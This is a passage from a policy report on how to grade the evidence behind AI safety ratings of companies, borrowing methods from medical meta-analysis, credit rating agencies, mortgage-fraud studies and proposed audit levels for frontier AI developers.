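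Moher and colleagues were less critical of quality scores than Jüni and colleagues. Of the methods they tried, quality weighting left the least unexplained variation between trials, and they saw no compelling evidence for judging flaws one by one rather than using a scale. They recommended using quality in the analysis, but as a check on how much the result changes.

Others wanted to drop quality scores altogether. The University of Bristol's lecture slides *Investigating and dealing with bias* quote the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who in 1994 called quality scoring "perhaps the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity". In 2001, Greenland and Keith O'Rourke noted that quality scores had predicted study results poorly, and suggested that quality has many dimensions that differ between applications and may not be additive. Peter Herbison and colleagues concluded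 in 2006 that researchers should stop adjusting meta-analyses by quality scores.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Weighting studies by quality leaves their bias in the result, but a reviewer can try to estimate the bias and remove it. Jüni and colleagues combined four studies of a common flaw, poor concealment, which lets the staff enrolling patients find out which treatment the next patient will get. In trials with poor or unclear concealment, odds ratios were on average 0.70 times those in trials with good concealment. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without treatment, so a lower number means a bigger apparent benefit.

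In an invented example, two trials are the same size. The first has poor concealment and an odds ratio of 0.60, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.80. The second has good concealment and an odds ratio of 0.90.

1. Divide the first trial's result by the average bias: 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. Most of the apparent benefit disappears.
2. Widen its interval, because the 0.70 is an estimate and the bias varies from trial to trial. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for odds ratios, the new interval runs from 0.52 to 1.42. The trial no longer shows clearly that the treatment works.
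3. Pool the two trials according to their precision. Because its interval is now wider, the first trial gets about a quarter of the weight.

| Method | First trial | Second trial | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-analysis | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Half weight for the first trial | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Bias adjustment | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The flawed trial still gets less weight, but only after the correction, and the reduction comes from an explicit estimate of how uncertain its bias is.

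In 2009 two groups of statisticians published fuller versions of this idea. Rebecca Turner and colleagues had assessors list each study's likely biases and give a range for the size and direction of each. Nicky Welton and colleagues estimated the biases from collections of earlier meta-analyses. Expert judgement can cover a problem that nobody has measured, though the experts may be wrong. Past data are less subjective, but reviewers who use them must assume that the new trials resemble the old ones.

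That assumption can fail. The University of Helsinki's *Quality of studies included* cites an analysis of 276 trials in which neither blinding nor concealment was reliably linked to effect size. If poor concealment did not bias the result in the invented example, dividing by 0.70 would hide a real benefit. Leaving out the flawed trials can also cause problems. *Stratification by quality-induced selection bias in a meta-analysis of clinical trials* reports that splitting trials by quality can introduce selection bias. It also reports that researchers have no agreed way to adjust their results using judgements about bias.

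Suhail Doi has defended quality scores. In *Evidence synthesis for medical decision making*, he objects that conventional meta-analyses ignore tangible information about the studies. The quality-effects model, which Doi and Lukman Thalib proposed in 2008, compares each study's quality with that of the best one, reduces the weight of weaker studies, and redistributes the weight they lose among the others. Doi, Barendregt and Onitilo acknowledge in *Methods for the bias adjustment of meta-analyses of published observational studies* that the prevailing view is against summary scores.

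The model uses relative quality, so it depends less on a score's absolute value. But its result is still a weighted average, so in the invented example it must fall between 0.60 and 0.90 whatever the weights, and it can reach 0.90 only if the flawed trial gets zero weight.

### What AI raters can borrow

A rater of AI companies could adopt the separate grade immediately, since it requires no estimate of how much companies exaggerate. Lab A would keep its score of 90 for capability testing, with a low evidence grade beside it. A regulator could then lighten supervision only for companies whose scores are well supported, much as medical panels reserve strong recommendations for stronger evidence.

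Grading specific claims instead of whole documents would also help. If self-reports are rarely more than 15 points too high, Lab A's 90 is good evidence that its testing deserves at least 70, but poor evidence that it deserves at least 85. A company that wants to look safe has little reason to invent a bad result, so a rater can usually trust an unflattering self-report more than a flattering one.

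Quality weights would cause an additional problem in a composite score. The studies in a meta-analysis all estimate the same thing, so giving one less weight doesn't change what the average estimates, but the indicators in a safety score measure different things. If a rater gives less weight to Lab A's capability testing because nobody has checked it, whistleblower protection counts for more, even though it is no more important to safety than before. And if every indicator rests on self-report, halving all the weights leaves the average unchanged.

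The starting levels are harder to transfer. Randomised trials start with a high grade because random allocation protects against a whole class of errors, including ones nobody has thought of. An outside check of an AI company has no comparable safeguard. The company may choose the checker, pay for the work and limit what the checker sees, so a rater can't assume third-party verification deserves a high grade without looking at how it was done.

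Bias adjustment needs data that AI raters mostly lack. Medical researchers could estimate the effect of poor concealment because they had many trials with and without it. AI raters would need cases in which a company rated itself and an outsider then measured the same thing. Suppose a rater had one such case for each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and that exaggeration varied between companies with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average exaggeration would then have a standard error of 5 points, and any single company's exaggeration could still be far from the average. This uncertainty is large compared with Lab A's 10-point lead over Lab B.

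Companies can also react to the adjustment. Drug companies do something similar when they hold back bad trials, but changing a reviewer's formula doesn't change how well a drug works. If a rater announces that it will subtract 15 points from every self-report, a company willing to exaggerate can claim 15 points more, so the deduction will mainly hurt candid companies. The rule might also help, if companies could avoid the deduction by letting someone check their claims. Either way, an estimate of bias from before the rule took effect could soon be out of date.

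## How credit rating agencies deal with weak information

Credit rating agencies often get their evidence directly from the organisation they are rating, which wants a good rating and usually pays the agency. Their position is therefore closer to that of AI safety raters than is the position of medical reviewers, who mostly grade studies that other people have published. The agencies have had to find ways to rate borrowers whose claims they can't fully check.

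### What a rating states

S&P Global Ratings (2025), one of the largest credit rating agencies, defines its rating of an issuer (a borrower that sells bonds) as a forward-looking opinion about the issuer's capacity and willingness to meet its financial commitments on time. The scale runs from AAA (extremely strong capacity) through BBB (adequate capacity) to D (default). Individual bonds get their own ratings, which also reflect collateral and who gets paid first if the issuer goes bankrupt.

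An issuer that cooperates can give the agency its accounts and internal documents, and access to its managers. S&P states that it doesn't audit this information and accepts no duty to verify it independently. Moody's says in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it depends on issuers to provide reliable information, but that its analysts try to be sceptical and to get independent verification. In practice, both agencies rely heavily on other people's checks, especially the annual audit of the issuer's accounts.

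The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 on credit rating agencies* (2009, amended several times since) requires agencies to make sure their information is of sufficient quality and comes from reliable sources, but doesn't require them to audit that information. Agencies must also tell readers to rely on a rating only to a limited degree.

### Refusing to rate

An agency can decline to give a rating. The EU regulation requires it to do so, or to withdraw an existing rating, if poor data or the complexity of a new kind of security raises serious questions about whether the agency can produce a credible rating.

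Moody's *Withdrawal of Credit Ratings* (2024) sets two conditions for withdrawing a rating because of inadequate information. The information must be too poor to assess the issuer effectively, and better information must be unlikely to arrive in the near future. The second condition protects an issuer whose accounts are merely late. A smaller agency, CI Ratings (2026), withdraws a rating if the issuer fails to disclose important information within a reasonable time.

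Moody's applied its policy to Warrington, an English council with almost £2 billion of debt. Paul Marinko reported in *Moody's withdraws Warrington's credit rating* that the council had five years of unaudited accounts. The council had a self-report in the form of draft accounts for 2024, but Moody's still decided that it lacked enough audited information. The agency also saw little prospect that England would soon clear its backlog of council audits, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Unitary council loses credit rating over delays in signing off of accounts*, so Warrington lost its rating partly because of a national problem.

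A rating agency can withdraw an issuer's ratings because of a single missing audit. 1819 News' *Moody's withdraws Montgomery County's bond ratings due to missing audit* describes an Alabama county with about $188 million of debt that lost its ratings in July 2025 because its 2023 audit was missing. Moody's had put both Warrington and Montgomery County under review before it withdrew their ratings.

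Agencies also withdraw ratings for harmless reasons, such as repayment of the debt. Moody's *Procedure for Withdrawal of Credit Ratings* therefore prescribes a sentence for the public announcement when inadequate information is the reason for a withdrawal. Without that sentence, investors might not realise that anything was wrong.

For some securities backed by pools of loans or bonds, Moody's withdraws the rating if the share of assets it has neither rated nor otherwise assessed exceeds a numerical limit. An AI rater could set a similar minimum for coverage, the share of indicators with any direct evidence. Self-reports count as direct evidence even though they are unchecked. Only Lab A's whistleblower score is inferred, so Lab A's coverage is two out of three (67%) and Lab B's is 100%. A 75% minimum would therefore leave only Lab B with a composite score.

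The threat of losing a rating is stronger in finance than it would be for AI companies. An issuer without a rating may have to pay more to borrow, so it has a reason to get its accounts audited. Mistral, which got an F from the Future of Life Institute, might well prefer no grade. Refusing to rate AI companies will encourage disclosure only if regulators, customers or investors treat a missing rating as a bad sign.

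### Marking ratings made from the outside

Agencies also rate some issuers that never asked for a rating. S&P has marked some ratings "pi", for public information. CreditRiskMonitor's *Standard and Poor's Rating Terms* explains that these ratings are based on an issuer's published financial information and other public material.

EU law requires more detail about unsolicited ratings. The agency must show them in a different colour and state whether the issuer took part in the process. It must also state whether it had access to the issuer's accounts, managers and internal documents. An issuer might take part by answering the agency's questions without letting it see anything confidential.

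Nearly all scorecards of AI companies are unsolicited, so the EU's rule would suit them well. A reader who saw only the Future of Life Institute's grades wouldn't know that OpenAI had answered the institute's survey and xAI had not. Under the rule, a survey answer would count only as participation, and a rater would have to say separately whether it had seen any internal evidence that the answer was true.

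Neither mark changes the rating itself. A researcher can't decide whether either one should just by comparing average solicited and unsolicited ratings. Unsolicited ratings might be lower because strong issuers are more willing to cooperate, because agencies are cautious when they know less, or because agencies favour the issuers that pay them.

Later defaults can distinguish the first explanation from the others. Suppose an agency gives the same rating to 200 issuers that cooperated and 200 that did not, and over the next ten years 40 of the cooperating issuers default but only 20 of the non-cooperating ones. The agency was harsher on the issuers that did not cooperate, but the defaults don't show whether it was being cautious or rewarding its clients.

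### V Scores and sensitivity tests

In 2008 Moody's began to publish the V Score, a separate measure of uncertainty for structured finance, meaning securities that pay investors from a pool of loans or other assets. Investment Executive reported at the launch that the score ran from one to five and showed how likely a rating was to change significantly because of uncertain assumptions and modelling. It combined factors including the adequacy of the data, the length and quality of the historical record, the complexity of the deal and its governance.

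The V Score did not change a deal's rating, just as a GRADE level does not change a medical estimate. Asset Securitization Report's *Assessing Analytic Uncertainties* describes the V Score as a relative ranking, so it could show which of two deals had the less certain rating, but not how far off either rating might be.

Moody's published sensitivity tests to deal with weak information. Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's Publishes Report on CLO Supplemental Risk Measures* gives an example for a collateralised loan obligation, a security backed by loans to companies. Expected loss is the default probability multiplied by the share of the money that investors don't recover.

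| | Original assumptions | Worse assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average default probability | 25% | 33% |
| Recovery after default | 45% | 40% |
| Expected loss on the pool | 13.75% | 19.8% |
| Rating the model indicates for the safest slice | Aaa | Aa3 |

Expected losses rise by 44%, but the rating of the safest slice falls only three steps and stays high, because the owners of the riskier slices take losses first. Investors can then see how much the uncertainty matters for a particular bond. The equivalent for Lab A would be to publish its mean of 80 together with the 70 it would get if both of its self-reports were 15 points too high. EU law now similarly requires credit rating agencies to explain how sensitive a rating is to its main assumptions and to give best-case and worst-case ratings.

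The V Score had some weaknesses that an AI rater should avoid. It mixed data quality with other sources of uncertainty, so readers of a poor score couldn't tell whether the data were bad or the deal was complicated. Moody's also gave one V Score to a whole deal, though uncertainty that could ruin the riskiest slice might not harm the safest. A single evidence grade for a whole AI company would have the same problem, because the evidence on its safeguards may be much better than the evidence on its whistleblower protection.

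### Unverified incomes before 2008

The US mortgage crisis gave researchers an unusually good record of what happens when people accept claims without checking them. *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) covers all 721,767 mortgages that one large US bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70% were low-documentation loans, where borrowers gave little or no proof of details such as their income. The bank sold more than 85% of its loans to investors.

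The researchers counted a loan as delinquent if the borrower was at least 60 days behind on payments or worse off, such as in foreclosure. They compared low-documentation loans with fully documented ones that reached the bank the same way. Some borrowers came directly, some through correspondents (brokers with long-term, nearly exclusive ties to the bank), and most through independent brokers who worked on commission.

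The researchers then estimated how much of each difference they could explain with what the bank knew when it made the loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

| Source of the loan | Extra delinquency on low-documentation loans | Share of the gap that the bank's information doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4.8 percentage points | 91% |
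| Correspondents | 10.6 percentage points | 91% |
| Independent brokers | 7.7 percentage points | 105% |

For independent brokers, the share exceeds 100% because the borrowers with less documentation looked very slightly better in the bank's records. The bank therefore had almost no warning from those records that these loans were worse.

Exaggerated income explains part of the gap. Fully documented borrowers were less likely to fall behind if they had higher incomes, but low-documentation borrowers who came through independent brokers were more likely to fall behind if they reported higher incomes. Jiang and colleagues used the documented loans to predict each low-documentation borrower's income from credit score, age, neighbourhood and other characteristics. Reported incomes exceeded these predictions by 28.7% on average (median 20.0%). For loans from independent brokers, a one-standard-deviation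 increase in this excess was associated with a delinquency rate 4.0 percentage points higher, about half of the gap between the two kinds of loan.

The estimate of exaggeration is less certain than the delinquency gap. The prediction explained only 6.9% of the variation in documented incomes, so it reveals little about any single borrower. The average exaggeration also depends on assuming that low-documentation borrowers didn't really earn more than similar borrowers who proved their income. This assumption is plausible because people with high incomes could get better terms by proving them, and the researchers left out the self-employed, who often have trouble documenting what they earn. But the researchers think that, outside the independent brokers' loans, the excess mostly reflects real differences in income.

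In comments on an earlier version, Bocian and Ernst recommended controlling explicitly for changes in house prices in each metropolitan area and for borrowers' debt-to-income ratios. The published version controls for house prices only at the state level.

*Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (2015) also found misreporting, but with a different method. Among the asset figures that mortgage borrowers reported, many more were just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Borrowers just above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, when the average delinquency rate was 20%. The difference was more than 40 points when nobody had verified the assets. An AI rater could similarly check whether unusually many test results fall just below the level at which a company's safety framework would require stronger safeguards.

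The bank charged very little for the extra risk. On fixed-rate loans, borrowers with low documentation paid about 0.24 percentage points more interest a year. Jiang and colleagues found that these borrowers were 9.4 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, after accounting for other differences. If the bank lost a quarter of the value of each additional delinquent loan, it would need almost ten years of the extra interest to cover the loss.

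This was partly because the problem stayed hidden for years. Low-documentation loans did not become considerably more delinquent than documented ones until 2007, and by then the bank had greatly expanded them. Low-documentation loans from independent brokers grew from 39% of its new loans in 2004 to 59% in late 2006. Selling loans to investors also gave the bank less reason to check them.

Even a lender who knew the average exaggeration could not have fixed the problem by discounting every reported income by the same percentage. Suppose two borrowers each earn $5,000 a month, but one reports $5,000 and the other $7,000, so the average exaggeration is 20%. Dividing both figures by 1.2 corrects the average, but the honest borrower then appears to earn $4,167 and the dishonest one $5,833. The lender would still wrongly rank the dishonest borrower higher.

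The study covers one bank's loans, not the ratings of the securities that investors bought. It doesn't show how much of the agencies' failure came from unverified incomes rather than other mistakes, such as underestimating how far house prices could fall. It does show that a lender can have detailed records on hundreds of thousands of people and still miss a large risk because nobody checked the most important figures.

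### Paying for a check of the loan files

After the crisis, agencies put more weight on due diligence, in which an outside firm checks the loan files. Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P Proposes Additional Ratings Focus on Due Diligence, Originator Performance and Warranties* (2008) reported that S&P wanted to consider these reviews in its ratings of mortgage securities. A later Inside Mortgage Finance article, *Review Results on Issuers, Reps and Warranties, Due Diligence Become Key Factors*, described agencies as requiring the results. Third-party due diligence is now one of the four main components of KBRA's *U.S. RMBS Rating Methodology* (2023), which covers securities backed by home loans.

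An agency can use such a review to adjust its estimate of losses. In an invented example, a pool contains 1,000 equal-sized loans. The agency expects 20% of fully documented loans to default and investors to lose half the value of each loan that defaults, for an expected loss of 10%. But nobody has checked the incomes of the borrowers in this pool, so the agency adds 8 percentage points to the default rate, roughly the gap that Jiang and colleagues found for independent brokers.

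| What the outside firm has checked | Default rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 14% |
| Half of the files, chosen by the issuer, with no problems | 24% | 12% |
| Every file, with no problems | 20% | 10% |

If the firm picks half of the files at random and finds no problems, the agency can assume the rest are similar and use an estimate close to 10%. If the issuer picks the files, the agency learns little about the rest. The same applies when an AI company chooses which models or documents an outside evaluator may examine.

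Unlike the quality weights that failed in medicine, this adjustment changes the estimated loss on a loan rather than the loan's influence on an average. It also gives the issuer a reason to pay for the check, because a higher expected loss means the issuer must back its bonds with more loans to get the same rating, which costs money. Lab A would have a similar reason to let outsiders examine its safeguards if its unchecked 80 counted for less than a checked 80.

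### Telling readers what nobody checked

The law also requires agencies to tell investors about weak evidence. Under the EU regulation, an agency must state prominently whether it considers the quality of its information satisfactory and how far it has verified what the issuer provided. If a type of issuer or security has little historical data, the agency must say so. For securities backed by pools of assets, it must disclose whether it assessed the due diligence itself or relied on someone else's assessment, and how that assessment affected the rating.

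In the United States, SEC Rule 17g-7 requires rating agencies to disclose information about data quality and due diligence. A methodology document from Egan-Jones, a US agency, covers whether and how verification of the underlying assets affects a rating.

An agency's statement about how far it verified its information is more useful than its statement about whether the information was satisfactory. An agency that calls its information unsatisfactory is close to admitting that it should not have issued the rating, so investors will probably read "satisfactory" nearly every time. The extent of verification is a fact that can differ from one rating to the next. In an AI scorecard, one sentence on each company's outside checks would tell readers more than a general warning that the publisher cannot verify companies' claims.

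### When the issuer pays

In testimony to the US Congress, Moody's said that it gives its analysis to the investing public for free. This helps small investors, but most of the money comes from issuers. An agency that is too strict may lose customers to a more lenient one. An issuer can also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the one that offers the best rating.

The European Union tries to limit this conflict by regulating both agencies and issuers. Analysts may not take part in fee negotiations, and their pay may not depend on how much revenue the agency gets from the issuers it rates. A lead analyst must stop working on an issuer after four years. An issuer that wants a rating for a securitisation must hire at least two agencies, which must work independently. Agencies must also disclose every issuer or security submitted to them for an initial review, even if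 the issuer never hires them for a final rating, so that investors can see when an issuer may have shopped around for a better rating.

It is hard to tell from an agency's decisions whether payment influenced them. GlobalCapital's *Rating agency mods in US RMBS are cause for vigilance, not complacency* discusses changes that Fitch, Moody's and S&P proposed to their criteria for US mortgage securities. Each proposal would have let issuers back their bonds with fewer loans. The agencies said that newer mortgage data justified lower loss estimates. That may be true, but agencies competing for customers would have had a reason to propose the same changes. Experiments that vary how auditors are paid can separate these explanations much better.

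The mortgage data provide some indirect evidence that incentives matter. Independent brokers earned money mainly by arranging more loans, whether or not borrowers repaid them. After accounting for what the bank knew about each borrower, the brokers' loans were about 3 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than the bank's own. For correspondents, who needed to keep the bank's business, the remaining difference was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Brokers may have encouraged false claims or just attracted riskier borrowers, and the data don't show which.

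The correspondents' close ties to the bank probably helped because the bank wanted accurate information, or at least had more use for it than the borrowers did. Close ties between a rater and the company it rates would have the opposite effect. An AI evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income has a reason to keep that developer happy, even if nobody asks it to change a result.

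### What defaults can test

Credit rating agencies eventually learn from defaults whether their ratings were right. If bonds rated BBB default as often as bonds rated BB, something is wrong with the ratings. EU law requires agencies to test their methods against historical experience and to publish default rates for each rating category every six months. An agency that trusted unaudited accounts too much could discover the mistake from its own default rates.

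Even this record has gaps. Moody's usually calculates default rates by assuming that issuers whose ratings it withdrew were about as likely to default as the rest. Suppose an agency rates 100 companies and withdraws 20 of the ratings at the start of the year. If 8 of the remaining 80 companies default, the adjusted default rate is 10%. But if the agency withdrew the 20 ratings because those companies were hiding bad news, and half of those companies default, the true rate for all 100 is 18%.

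AI raters have almost no such record for the failures that worry them most. If nine companies operated for five years without a catastrophe, and each company's year were treated as an independent trial, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the annual risk was below about 6.4% per company. A 6.4% annual risk of catastrophe would be intolerable, and nine companies are far too few to show that those graded B are safer than those graded D. Smaller failures, such as security breaches or safeguards that outsiders manage to bypass, happen more often and can test some of the indicators. But low-documentation mortgages looked fine until house prices fell, and a company that handles small failures well may likewise be unprepared for something much worse.

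Even without a history of disasters, an AI rater can refuse to grade a company, flag a score that rests only on public information, or state what nobody has verified. It could also apply a numerical discount without that history, based on comparisons between companies' claims and outside checks.

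## How to grade the evidence behind an AI safety indicator

Self-report, third-party verification and inference are useful labels, but each covers evidence of widely varying quality. Third-party verification might mean that a contractor spent two weeks sending prompts to a model, or that a government institute studied the design of the model's safeguards. A rater who gives both the same grade will overrate the contractor's test or underrate the institute's study.

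In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Meta named eight outside organisations that had worked on its model before release. Some tested the model itself. Scale AI, for example, checked whether it resisted harmful requests. Four others worked on biological risks, and their tasks included modelling threats, designing experiments and interpreting results. This help can improve a company's tests, but a firm that helped design a test isn't an independent judge of it.

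A rater can make these differences visible by recording seven properties of the evidence.

| Property | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | An outside body that wrote its own report | The rated company |
| Who checked it | A named body with relevant expertise | Nobody |
| What access the checker had | Internal records, staff, and models without safeguards | The public product |
| Who paid the checker | Someone other than the company | The company, especially if it is a major customer |
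| How directly it bears on the indicator | A test of the released system | A test of a related system |
| How old it is | Nothing important has changed since | It predates a new model or policy |
| Whether a false statement carries a penalty | A law in force covers the statement | No law covers it |

The rater can then summarise the record with an evidence grade, using medicine's four levels, from high to very low. The record is worth publishing too, because two scores with the same low grade might need different fixes, such as a fresh test or a more independent tester.

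### How deep an outside check goes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies whose models are at most a year behind the state of the art. Each level gives auditors more access than the one before and requires readers to take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
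| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Several systems in more depth, safety documents, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors |
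| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The inner workings of every model, training data, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and read what the company gives them. They can find capabilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its other documents. They would probably miss a capability that takes skill to bring out, and they can't tell whether staff follow the documented process.

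At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also interview staff to learn how people make decisions in practice. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but probably not a secret training run.

At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as they happen and search records of computing use for training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be trying to cheat. They arrive unannounced, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrow this level from arms control and suggest that countries might need it to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

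According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments in January 2026 fell short even of AAL-1 because they relied on public information and publicly available products. Some very recent assessments had reached AAL-1, which was the peak of current practice. The testing OpenAI and Google DeepMind described in the survey looks close to AAL-1. OpenAI let evaluators use a version of its model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. The longest continuous access companies reported was "more than two weeks", although the survey offered options up to "more than five weeks". METR's recent work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, because it drew on non-public data and examined the company's research as a whole.

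Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. They thought that with heavy investment from companies and funders, AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027.

A high level means that the auditors' conclusion is well supported, not that the company is safe, since a thorough audit can find very poor safeguards. The levels also describe what auditors do rather than how often they are right, so a rater can't use them to work out how many points to take off a score. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that test AI systems and would benefit if companies bought more audits.

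### What a certificate covers

A company may also cite a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, runs a programme called STAR for AI that separates self-assessment from outside certification. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company reaches Level 1 by completing a questionnaire about its security controls, without a third-party audit. It can earn an extra badge by having software score its answers, but it stays at Level 1.

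Level 2 requires outside assurance. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced in November 2025 that Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to achieve it. The Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes the version launched that month, which combines a certificate for the company's AI management system with a completed questionnaire. An accredited body issues the certificate, but the company writes the questionnaire answers. A rater should therefore find out which controls the auditor examined before treating everything in a Level 2 listing as verified. The badge for automated scoring shouldn't raise an evidence grade much, because software can find gaps and contradictions in a company's answers but can't determine whether the answers are true.

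### Who pays the evaluator

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their outside evaluators had financial or governance ties to them, or a "material commercial dependency", meaning the evaluator relies on the company for a significant part of its business.

OpenAI listed METR and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, as having none of these ties. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as free of governance ties only, which suggests that OpenAI pays them. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which tried to break through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, are on none of the three lists. OpenAI also gives evaluators free use of its models, but doesn't count this as a financial incentive because evaluators mainly use the models for the evaluations.

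Google DeepMind said that it pays evaluators for their time, checks their independence beforehand, and never makes payment conditional on their conclusions. It also said it had commissioned tests from organisations with no financial or governance ties to it. Either some of its evaluators worked unpaid, or it was using a looser definition of independence. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests. The published table shows no answers from Anthropic or Meta about their evaluators' ties.

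An evaluator may still hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

Control over publication can matter as much as payment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over what their own system cards or model cards report about outside tests. Evaluators also need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release. METR published a report after OpenAI had reviewed it, and stated that the review hadn't changed the report's conclusions. That statement is useful evidence because it comes from the evaluator. Even an unpaid government institute depends on a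 company's goodwill for early access, so a rater shouldn't assume it is free of pressure.

### Whether the evidence fits the indicator

An accurate test can still examine the wrong system or an outdated version of the right one. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier system that only the company's staff use. A company can also change how a system behaves without changing the model, for example by connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter. An audit done before the change is then weaker evidence about the system customers are using.

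Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made what it called very minor fine-tuning changes (further training) to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations. The model card didn't mention them. Such changes probably matter little, but a reader of the card would have had no reason to ask about them.

Evidence also ages at different speeds. A review of a company's board may remain useful for a year, while a test of its filters can go out of date in days. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an important assumption no longer holds. A rater can similarly list the events that would lower a grade, such as a new model or a change to the safety framework, instead of setting one expiry date for all evidence.

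### When a false statement carries a penalty

A company has more reason to be accurate if it could be fined for lying. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

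This is a reason to trust some self-reports more, but only if they are specific. If a company claims that a named outsider tested its model, a prosecutor could disprove the claim by showing that the tester never saw the model. "We take testing seriously" is too vague to disprove. A fine would also do little about wording that is accurate but reassuring, like Anthropic's public account of its research speed-up. For the largest developers, $1 million is a small sum, so the bad publicity from a case might deter them more than the fine.

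A company's signature on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice shouldn't raise a grade by itself. The Future of Life Institute describes the Code as non-binding guidelines that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The Act is binding, and it allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models for giving it false or misleading information. A company's statement to the Commission therefore deserves more trust than the same statement in a blog post.

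The Future of Life Institute also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect by the time of its July report. A rater should give credit for a penalty only if the law was in force when the company made the statement and covers both that company and that kind of claim.

### Why admissions deserve more trust than praise

Companies sometimes report things that make them look bad, and they have little to gain by inventing them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their safety tests only after many teams inside the company had started using the model. It also said that it has no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities if a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk.

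Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose half of all labs have poor safeguards. When asked, half of those labs admit it and the rest claim their safeguards are good. Of the labs with good safeguards, 98% say so and 2% wrongly report a problem.

- If a lab reports poor safeguards, the chance that they really are poor is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.02) = 96%.
- If a lab reports good safeguards, the chance that they really are good is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50) = 66%.

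Both labs have filled in the same questionnaire and nobody has checked either of them, but the admission is much stronger evidence.

It isn't always clear which statements go against a company's interests. A developer that reports an alarming hacking capability may both worry regulators and impress customers. A company can also admit to a minor weakness to make the rest of a document more believable, or admit to only part of a larger problem. A rater should give the higher grade only to the admission itself, and should assume the problem is at least as serious as the company admits.

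### Two rules from business indices

Two recent indices of how businesses are coping with AI have explicit rules for grading evidence. Neither measures safety, but both have to account for companies that describe themselves too favourably.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *AI Exposure and AI Resilience*, calculate a confidence value for each rating. Assessors give the evidence 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of five properties: directness, timeliness, completeness, independence, and agreement between sources. The average of the five is the evidence quality, *Q*. If several people have rated the company on a five-point scale, the index also measures how far they agree:

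*A* = 1 − (sum of the ratings' distances from their median) / (2 × number of ratings)

confidence = the lower of *Q* and *A*

In the paper's example, evidence with marks of 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 has a quality of 0.8. Three assessors give ratings of 4, 4 and 5, so their agreement is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Confidence is therefore 0.8, which counts as high because it is above 0.75.

Taking the lower of *Q* and *A* stops agreement between assessors from hiding weak evidence. Suppose three people read Lab A's system card and all give its capability testing the same rating. Their agreement, *A*, is 1, but they all relied on the same unchecked document. If the card is direct, recent and complete, but no independent source supports it, its marks are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so *Q* is 0.6. Confidence is then 0.6, whereas averaging *Q* and *A* would give 0.8.

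Even so, 0.6 counts as medium confidence, which is generous for a claim nobody outside the lab has checked. The rule averages the five properties, so recency and good writing can offset a lack of independent support. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds and weights still need testing against real cases.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) uses scores from 0 to 10 and adds a fixed amount of uncertainty for each type of source.

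| Source | Added uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Structured public data, such as financial filings | 0.00 |
| Other public material, such as transcripts of calls with investors | 0.08 |
| Private information that comes with supporting evidence | 0.18 |
| Unverified claims by managers | 0.30 |

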